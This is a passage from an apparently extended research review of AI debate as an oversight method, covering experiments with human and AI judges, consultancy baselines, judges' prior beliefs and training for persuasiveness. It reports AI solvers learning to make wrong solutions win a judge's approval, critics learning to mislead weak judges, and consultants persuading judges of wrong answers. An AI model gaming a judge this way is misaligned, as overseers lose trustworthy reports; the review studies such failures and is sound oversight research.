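|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
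| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

In the top three rows, the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge alone, and the judge checked what the critic told it. In the bottom two, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less when a critic was present, treating its opinion as testimony to summarise. The experiment had only five pairings, and a better critic always coincided with a judge that checked its claims, so it cannot show whether either would be enough without the other.

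When debate helped, it mainly led AI judges to approve fewer bad solutions. Their approval rate for bad solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected good ones about as often as before. Approving a bad solution does more harm in training, since rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

Adding a critic helped less when the judge already did well after hearing only the proposer. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the top row with a model as large as the debaters, the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger judge scored much higher than the smaller one after hearing only the proposer, but about the same after a debate. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions also cut the gain, to 7.3 points, mostly because the judge did better without a critic.

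Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's opening assessment. In the pairings where debate helped, adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. This seems to conflict with Fluet and Lanzi's model, in which the right to reply is essential. But the questioner in that model always wants the other side to lose, whereas Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer and did not train it to win. A critic trained to win would have more reason to raise doubts about good solutions, so rebuttals might matter more.

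### Did assigned wrong answers make consultancy look bad?

Debate might outperform standard consultancy only because consultants are sometimes assigned wrong answers to defend. A real adviser would usually defend the answer it believed, and a capable one would usually be right.

The results of Michael and colleagues give an idea of how much this could matter. Their human judges were right about 88% of the time with a consultant who defended the correct answer and 60% of the time with one who defended the wrong answer. If a consultant defends the correct answer with probability q, the judges' expected accuracy is

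0.88q + 0.60(1 − q).

This equals debate's 84% when q is about 0.86, so if the judges behaved the same way, a human adviser who was right more than 86% of the time would give them higher average accuracy than the debates did. The objection could easily explain the ten-point difference in average accuracy.

The reason for having an opponent is still to protect the judge when the adviser is wrong. In the open consultancies of Kenton and colleagues, where the AI consultant chose its own answer, the AI judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. In the matching version of debate, one debater defended the answer it would have chosen and the other had to oppose it. Compared with consultancy, the judges did slightly worse when the chosen answer was right and much better when it was wrong. Whether this improves average accuracy depends on how often the AI system makes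 mistakes, but debate makes training less likely to reinforce them.

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues are stronger evidence, because the proposer never had to defend an answer that contradicted its own assessment. A critic still helped in three of the five pairings. To check whether the judge simply benefited from more computation, the researchers also gave it two consultants, each with its own solution. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points. At least on the programming problems where they tried this, adding a consultant did not substitute for adding a critic.

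I think this is enough to reject the claim that debate's advantage comes entirely from an unfair baseline. But the 2026 results are better evidence for an independent critic who may agree with the answer than for an opponent who must object to everything. They also come from AI judges working on tasks with checkable answers.

### Testing whether the opponent restores the evidence

Experimenters could test the opponent's contribution directly by tracking the missing evidence as well as the verdict. The hidden-story format suits this because the whole argument pool comes from one text:

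1. People who have read the story mark the passages that settle each question before anyone debates it.
2. Consultants and debaters argue in front of human judges, and the researchers record which of the marked passages appear.
3. A new group of human judges reads the consultancies for the wrong answer with the missing passages added, without comment and without an opponent.
4. Another group reads the debates with those passages removed, along with every reference to them.

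If the opponent helps mainly by supplying evidence, adding the passages in the third step should make judges nearly as accurate as those who see a debate, and removing them in the fourth should make judges much less accurate. If adding the passages makes little difference, judges need the opponent to explain why the evidence matters. If judges of a debate remain just as accurate without the passages, visible disagreement alone may be making them more careful, as two presenters seem to have done in the 1972 experiment.

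About fifty independent judges per group would usually be enough to detect the difference between 60% accuracy with a dishonest human consultant and 84% in debate. The researchers could also repeat the debates with an honest debater who had not read the decisive passage. If accuracy fell to the level of consultancy, debate's advantage would come mostly from the opponent's knowledge, and developers could not rely on debate wherever one system might know something the other does not.

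## How much of the verdict comes from what the judge already believed?

A debater may supply every argument the opponent left out and still lose because the judge had already decided. If judges mostly keep the answer they started with, the arguments they see matter less than either side of the dispute about selection assumes.

A judge's prior beliefs can affect the verdict in two ways. The judge may look for information that agrees with those beliefs, which psychologists call selective exposure, or may give more weight to the parts of the material that agree with them. A debate protocol can limit selective exposure by deciding what the judge reads, but uneven weighting can happen even if the judge sees the whole argument pool.

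### Choosing what to read

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies in which nearly 8,000 participants could choose between information that supported their view and information that challenged it. The average preference for supporting information was d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation, and people chose it roughly twice as often as challenging information.

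The preference for information that agreed with people's existing views was stronger among closed-minded people and for views that people held with conviction or tied to their values. It was weaker when people were already confident that they were right. People preferred challenging information when it helped them achieve a goal. A debate judge who earns more for a correct verdict is in that position and usually has no attachment to either answer, so selective exposure should be weaker than average in most debates. It could be stronger on a question about vaccines or the death penalty.

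Many debate judges have few choices to make. They can reread one side and skim the other, and in some experiments they can ask questions or decide when to stop. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *confirmation bias*, the questions people ask depend heavily on the options they have. In one experiment, researchers described an interviewee as an introvert or an extrovert, then had participants choose interview questions from a list. The questions were loaded, and participants mostly chose those that presumed the description was right. When a later version offered more neutral questions, people mainly chose informative ones and leaned only slightly towards confirming the description.

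In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people much more freedom to search. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, revised their probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them also received six research questions that the AI had written to help them check its answer.

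This guidance didn't help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than it would have by always accepting the AI's answer. On average, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when the answer was right.

Some increase in confidence can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction 40% of the time when the AI is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Someone who starts at 75% confidence and finds no contradiction should rise to 83%, and someone who finds one should drop to 27%. Averaged over the wrong answers, confidence should therefore fall to about 60%. The participants' confidence rose, so they apparently overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake.

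In their explanations, several people said that they had found nothing against the AI's answer and took this as support for it. One said they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts who reviewed the suggested research questions for the AI's wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs. But confidence could also have risen if people searched impartially and overrated their searches.

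### Weighing the same evidence unequally

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment on the second route. It used 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies of whether executions deter murder, one finding that they do and the other that they don't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither side always had the better study.

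Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and saw more faults in the other. They also said that reading the two studies had strengthened their original opinion. This strengthening, called attitude polarisation, would be a serious problem for debate, because a good argument for the truth could make a judge who already believed a falsehood more certain of it.

The finding that people rate evidence in a biased way has held up better than the finding that mixed evidence polarises them. Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993 and again found biased ratings. But polarisation appeared mainly in people's own reports of how their opinions had changed, and there was little of it when the researchers compared opinions before and after. Guess and Coppock ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty for *Does Counter-Attitudinal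 Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), and found no evidence that opposing information strengthened people's original views. People may rate unwelcome evidence harshly and still shift their opinions somewhat towards it.

People can weigh evidence unequally without being stubborn. *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this can happen because people judge a claim and the reliability of its source together, then lose track of how one judgment depended on the other.

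Suppose a judge is 80% sure of a claim and consults two strangers. Each stranger has a 50% chance of being reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, and is otherwise guessing. One supports the claim and the other rejects it. Their opinions cancel, so the judge should still be 80% sure. The judge should also rate the first stranger as 55% likely to be reliable and the second as only 26%, because the first agreed with what the judge already thought was probably true. Now each stranger supplies another independent piece of evidence for the side they took before. The evidence is still balanced, so the judge should remain 80% sure. But a judge who treats the two reliability ratings as established facts will give the first stranger more weight, in effect counting the original belief twice, and end up 87% sure.

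A debate offers some protection against this, because the judge knows each debater had to argue for its side, so the judge can't infer much from which side it took. But the judge can still carry an early impression into the next round, as Carlson and Russo's jurors did.

### Judges who expect the AI to be right

The most common prior belief in oversight may be that the AI is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment with 192 people, who chatted with an AI model before answering difficult two-choice questions. Half first read the AI's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn each. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that the arguments improved accuracy on questions where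 the AI was wrong, but they found no overall advantage.

It is hard for a protocol to do better than simply trusting an AI that is usually right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, there are three right answers for every wrong one, so a protocol that makes judges reject 5% of the right answers must also make them reject more than 15% of the wrong ones to improve overall accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same 5% loss means that judges must reject more than 95% of the wrong answers.

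Judges' own knowledge can also make a protocol look better than it is. In a 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Those who sent none did best. Perhaps people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If so, the advantage will shrink as models come to know everything the judges know. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the figures don't show that the conversations made people less accurate.

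### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 human judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether asymptomatic people can carry as much virus as those with symptoms. Each judge gave an answer, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, whom they could question, and then answered again.

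| Human judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Debate's advantage over consultancy differed between the groups almost entirely because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

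Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which judges listen to a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so those judges would have scored better by always saying 50%.

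Some of debate's advantage may come from how the judges were chosen. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then selected 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also had more practice by then.

The experiment also tests strong prior beliefs less directly than you might expect from its subject. Before any discussion, sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges, so a judge's general view of the pandemic was a weak predictor of whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. Many of the claims, such as one about how flight helped bats resist viruses, have no obvious connection to the political dispute.

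Judges' confidence in the particular answer mattered more. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence.

### Ten technologies that most people know little about

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment in which the general belief was much more closely tied to the question. Its five parts yielded 507 decisions by human judges. Each judge first chose between two general statements about a scientific or technological development, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two more specific statements that fitted those general views. In the aircraft example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only funded exploratory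 research and gave up. Someone who thinks that no reliable supersonic aircraft ever flew will probably choose the second. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant.

Of the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in consultancies, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. In the debates, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

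The debate and consultancy groups started with different accuracy, and people who simply guessed again would drift towards 50%, but this can't easily explain the whole improvement after debate. Of the 23 people who changed their answer after a debate, 19 moved to the right one. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, about 13 or 14 would have done so. However, a final accuracy of 57.6% in a debate group this small is not clearly better than chance, or than the 48.8% after consultancy. The result is better evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it makes human verdicts reliable.

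The general belief still mattered. Judges whose general belief was true went from 62% to 70% after a debate, and those whose general belief was false went from 20% to 44%. Debate reduced the gap between the groups from 42 points to 26. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 23 points before and 24 after.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carried over to a related question. For example, after a debate about the ban on supersonic flights, the judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the debated question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign of transfer because it is close to the 57.6% for judges who answered the debated question. But the margin of error on the difference runs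 from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the correction may not have transferred at all.

No specialists checked the statements, and some of the answers are open to dispute. For example, one statement treated as true in the experiment is that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### How often arguments overcame the first answer

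Both experiments recorded each judge's answer before and after the arguments, so we can compare how often right and wrong answers changed. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Human judges | Right at first, then misled | Wrong at first, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
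| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate was no better than a lone adviser at correcting judges' mistakes, but it led far fewer judges to abandon a right answer. This fits the idea that an opponent mainly protects the judge from a misleading case, and it shows why debate also helps judges who already know something.

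When judges heard from a single consultant, the side the consultant argued influenced the verdict more than the judges' initial beliefs did. In the consultancies of Rahman and colleagues, judges kept their first answer 86% of the time when the consultant argued for it and 40% of the time when the consultant argued against it, a difference of 46 points. The judges' first answers made a smaller difference of about 27 points. When the consultant argued for a given answer, 86% of the judges who had already chosen it ended with it, compared with 60% of those who had not. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often provoked resistance, but judges who disagreed with the consultant switched to the consultant's answer more often than not.

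In debates, where judges heard both sides, their first answers mattered more. Judges kept them 74% of the time in one experiment and 75% in the other. Two unrelated choices between two answers would match half of the time, so roughly half of the judges may have stuck to their first answer while the other half decided afresh. Even that estimate may overstate the influence of prior belief, because some people kept a right answer after the debate gave them good reasons to, and the questions people get right at first are probably also those on which the true side is easier to argue.

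Prior belief therefore limits how much the selection of arguments can affect the verdict, but the arguments still matter. About a quarter of the verdicts changed, with 74 changes toward the truth and 43 away from it in one experiment, and 19 toward and 4 away in the other. Neither experiment shows how the same judge would have responded to a different selection of arguments from the same two sides. The selection can sway a judge more if they have no settled view or little confidence in it.

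### Panels of human judges

After collecting the judges' answers, Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three people who had read debates on the same question. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the ordinary majority, 47 instead of 45, so its advantage is very uncertain.

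The gain from voting is about what one would expect from independent judges. If each of three people has a probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

People who read a debate and then answered the same question were right about 59% of the time on average. A majority vote of three judges with that accuracy is right about 63% of the time. Voting makes things worse when each judge's accuracy is below 50%. For example, three judges who are each right 41% of the time produce a correct majority only 37% of the time. Voting therefore amplifies whatever tendency the judges share, and here the debate had moved that tendency towards the truth before the votes were combined.

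Discussing the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. In another part of the experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion. For people who instead discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy was 50.5% before the debate, 54.3% after it, and 57.1% after the discussion, and neither increase was statistically significant.

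### AI judges with beliefs of their own

AI judges responded less consistently. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after Carro and colleagues' debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was just short of statistically significant, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly, so the debates probably could do little to improve their accuracy and could sometimes lower it.

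The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's results largely matched what the theory of attitude polarisation predicts. After a debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief instead rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, so these figures partly measure how each model balanced the two instructions.

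Assigned beliefs may also be a poor substitute for human ones. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 opinions of each human judge. When the debaters knew the profile, these AI judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. But when judging debates, they agreed with the person they were imitating only 66% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o did without a profile (68%). The study's additional tests on climate claims used only AI judges, so they don't show how people with strong views on climate change would respond.

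When Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a debate, the majority tended to win whether or not it was right. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the true general belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges with the true belief switched more often even though they had reported more confidence beforehand. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

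Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time. The difference between mixed and uniform panels was clear with seven judges but not with three. The human discussions showed no strong tendency either way, with six of the 127 people moving to the right answer and seven moving away from it.

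## Does choosing the most persuasive arguments favour the truth?

In a single debate, the judge's first answer limits how much the arguments can change the verdict. In training, the same judge rules on many thousands of debates, and each verdict makes the winning kind of argument more common. Eventually the debaters mostly use whatever has worked best on that judge. If whoever selects the arguments controls the verdict, the judge's accuracy should fall as training continues. But it should rise if having an opponent makes selection harmless, because the debater for the true answer gets better at exposing flaws in the other side's arguments.

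### How selection for persuasiveness works

Best-of-N sampling picks among arguments the model already writes, so it will hardly ever find one that the model almost never produces. Training changes the model itself, so when an argument earns a high reward, the model becomes slightly more likely to write similar ones, including on other questions. A weakness of the judge found on one question can therefore affect all of them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that best-of-N cannot show this spread, but they consider the method strong enough to show where training is heading. In their experiments, it changed win rates by more than 20 percentage points, far more than a single step of training would.

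Whether stronger selection favours the truth depends on each side's best possible arguments, which can differ greatly from its average ones. Suppose each side draws N arguments at random from a pool and shows its best to a judge, who scores both from 0 to 10 and picks the side with the higher score. In pool A, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10 for the true answer's arguments, and between 0 and 8 for the false answer's. In pool B, arguments for the true answer all score between 4 and 8, while those for the false answer range from 0 to 10.

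| Candidates per side | True answer wins, pool A | True answer wins, pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 28% |
| 16 | 99% | 2% |

The figures for pool A come from the formula 1 − 0.8ᴺ/2, because the true side wins if any of its N arguments scores above 8, and otherwise the two sides are equally likely to win. The two pools look identical without selection, but with selection the judge is almost always right in pool A and almost always wrong in the other pool.

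A judge who hears only one adviser does badly even in pool A. If the judge accepts any argument that scores above 6, an adviser with 16 candidate arguments persuades the judge at least 99% of the time, whichever answer it defends, so the judge is right about half of the time.

### The 2024 tournament

Khan and colleagues ran the first large test of how accuracy changes with persuasiveness. They wanted a measure of persuasiveness that did not depend on knowing the right answers, since a developer using debate would not know them. Each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers, and the average share of verdicts that a debater won was its win rate. From these win rates they calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

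1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

When choosing the best of 16 candidates, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 had −60. At these ratings, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of their debates.

The tournament had 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection, and an AI judge that could not read the story being debated. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The AI judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' rating, as in pool A.

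In consultancy, the AI judge's accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had made them good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so their defences of wrong answers had more room to improve.

The table shows accuracy with their strongest debaters and consultants.

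| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The AI judge did poorly with consultants partly because it usually agreed with them. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this experiment and its successor, reports that the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that believes the consultant regardless of the answer is right only half the time. The decline in consultancy may therefore be due as much to this particular judge as to consultancy itself.

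There is much less evidence that human judges also become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. The main human experiment used only the strongest debater. Khan and colleagues tried two weaker debaters in a smaller experiment, with 519 human judgements, and the judges were less accurate in those debates. This fits the AI results, but the questions were different. The two weaker debaters also led to similar accuracy, although AI judges had rated them 139 points apart, so people and AI models apparently differ in what persuades them.

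### Where the advantage of the true side came from

Debaters in this tournament could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The stronger debaters used more genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues also ran versions in which the debaters could only quote or could only argue. Their AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. So the quotations helped the true side, while the debaters' own prose helped the false side. A story usually contains better evidence for what happened in it than for what didn't, which would make its quotations resemble pool A.

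The human judges' mistakes suggest that better selection would have led them to the correct answer even more often. The judges were wrong in 12% of the debates, and in two-thirds of those the debater for the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Often the debater hadn't used a passage in the story that clearly settled the question.

Another part of the advantage may have come from the models' tendency to avoid arguing for falsehoods. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when defending a wrong answer, and reduced the problem by choosing plausible wrong answers and adjusting the instructions. The advantage might be smaller with a model that defended wrong answers as readily as correct ones.

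The result also seems to depend on the debaters having a text that the judge can't see. Other researchers repeated the comparison with seven AI models, using questions where the debaters had no such text but reasoned better than the AI judge. In this setup, more persuasive debaters no longer led to more accurate verdicts. Without a text to quote, the debater arguing for the true answer lacks its most distinctive kind of evidence.

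### Training debaters to win

Researchers at Anthropic trained debaters in 2023 but found no significant gain in judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain.

They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on debates about hidden stories. Each time the debater in training spoke, they sampled two speeches, played out the rest of the debate after each, and recorded the AI judge's final confidence in the debater's side. They then adjusted the model to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence. A two-turn debate gives three comparisons, one between the two opening speeches and two between replies, with one pair of replies for each opening. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to imitate human verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing with consultants.

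Over training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the AI judge became four percentage points more accurate, although nobody had told the debater which answers were right. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, with the judge accepting their answer about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend. The earlier decline in consultancy did not reappear with this less gullible judge, which supports the suspicion that the earlier judge's gullibility had caused much of it.

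Training also led the debater to quote almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultant quoted less after training, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers then tested both on a different AI judge that had not been used in training. The correlation between success with one judge and success with the other was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Debaters seem to have learned what appealed to judges more generally, while consultants seem to have learned what appealed to one judge.

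Arnesen and colleagues also separated the value of hearing two sides from the value of having them answer each other.

| What the AI judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores combined | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with a debate than with a single consultant. Seven of those points came from hearing a case for each answer, even though neither consultant had seen the other's case. Judges were also as accurate with one-turn debates, which leave no chance to reply, as with two-turn debates. The true side benefited from having its evidence next to the other side's, and rebuttal added little that the judge could use. This result is weaker than Irving and colleagues hoped for in 2018, because on hard questions the decisive argument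 may well be a rebuttal.

### Turning up the pressure on a pixel judge

In all of these experiments the researchers assigned the answers. In training for real work, a system would choose its own answer, and developers would care most about whether it chose well. A more recent version of the 2018 pixel experiment measures this. The judge, a small image classifier, sees four of an image's 36 squares. An agent names what the image shows and then picks squares to support the claim, either alone or taking turns with an opponent. The experimenters could set how well the agent picked squares, from random to the best possible.

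The experiments used six sets of images and a judge trained on randomly chosen squares. With a lone adviser, stronger selection made the adviser's claims less accurate on all six sets, by between 3.1% and 22.8%. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly the same. Debate was therefore much more accurate than a lone adviser on every set when selection was strongest. But it was never more than 2.9% better than a lone adviser with no skill at selection, whose score came from averaging the judge's opinion over many random samples.

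Neither view predicted a flat line. The cause may be that the judge had not been trained on squares chosen to influence it. When the experimenters trained the judge on the kind of selections it would face, the lone adviser did about as well as debate. In one version with handwritten digits, the judge was right 96% of the time with an adviser and 92% with the best form of debate. An AI judge that has learned how its evidence was selected can apparently correct for the selection by itself, at least with pixels. But the training used the true labels of thousands of images, and nothing similar exists for the questions people most need help with.

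### Selecting solutions to problems

Arcadia Alignment ran a comparable test on 28 programming, visual-puzzle and formal-proof questions, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the solutions and weaker AI models to judge them. They sampled 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques of each solution, which let them calculate how often the chosen solution would be correct for any strength of selection among solutions or critiques.

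Selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles. On the programming questions, the judge approved of the chosen solutions more often, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic reversed this drop in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal as well raised accuracy on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

But choosing the most damaging critique was no better than using an ordinary one. Arcadia Alignment caution that their samples were too small to detect modest effects and that the questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter. If the result holds, having an opponent protects the truth more than the opponent's skill in selecting arguments does, whereas the second view relies on both.

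### What happened over a full training run

The most realistic evidence comes from the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues. One player solves mathematics problems, another criticises the solutions, and a weaker AI model judges. The researchers compared this setup with training the solver on the same judge's approval without a critic. Neither reward used the correct answers, which were available only for measurement.

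They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose approval is unrelated to correctness. To see why it is more informative than the approval rate, suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct.

| | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Approval rate | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 80% | 0.58 |
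| Later in training | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 96% | 0.24 |

The solver's reward has gone up and its mathematics hasn't improved at all. It has learned to make wrong solutions look right.

Something like this happened without a critic. The judge's approval kept rising while its reliability fell steadily, and after an early peak the solver's accuracy fell too. The solver had learned to win approval in ways that didn't depend on being right, and the judge's checks became shorter and more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver stayed near its peak accuracy, which was slightly higher (74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic). Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

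The two-point gain is small, and its statistical support is weaker than it looks because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot stop training then.

The critic slowed the judge's decline but did not stop it. Kenton and colleagues showed this more clearly by weakening the judge, allowing it no hidden reasoning and a reply of fewer than fifty words. Even with a critic, the weaker judge's reliability fell faster than the normal judge's. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic alone. However, reliability started lower and still declined at about the same rate as with the normal judge. In preliminary tests, the extra reply made no difference to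 the normal judge.

Several of their smaller experiments help explain why persuasion can outrun truth:

- They trained a critic on the correct answers, rewarding it for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic can know the truth without being able to get it across to the judge.
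- They trained on a fifth of the problems. Skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. The researchers suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics.
- They showed the judge two of the solver's solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. Reliability fell faster than with one solution at a time. Seeing two cases side by side helped the judge of Arnesen and colleagues, but there the two cases always supported different answers, one of them correct.

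They also told the solver to give wrong answers, or the critic to mislead the judge. The solver soon ignored its instruction, because solving problems correctly earned more reward. But when the judge was weak, training did not stop the critic from misleading it. The reward favoured honesty only in the solver, because the judge could partly check the solver's answers but not the critic's objections.

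Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding, but unlike best-of-N, a long training run gives the solver time to find whatever a fixed critic misses.

### Better solutions from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment, also on mathematics, in which the solver improved while the AI judge became less reliable. The critic learned to make severe but unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. With a weak judge, the solver was still more accurate than one trained without a critic, though the published comparison comes from a single run. The critic always spoke last and gained nothing by admitting that a solution was right, and the experimenters consider both to be flaws in the protocol.

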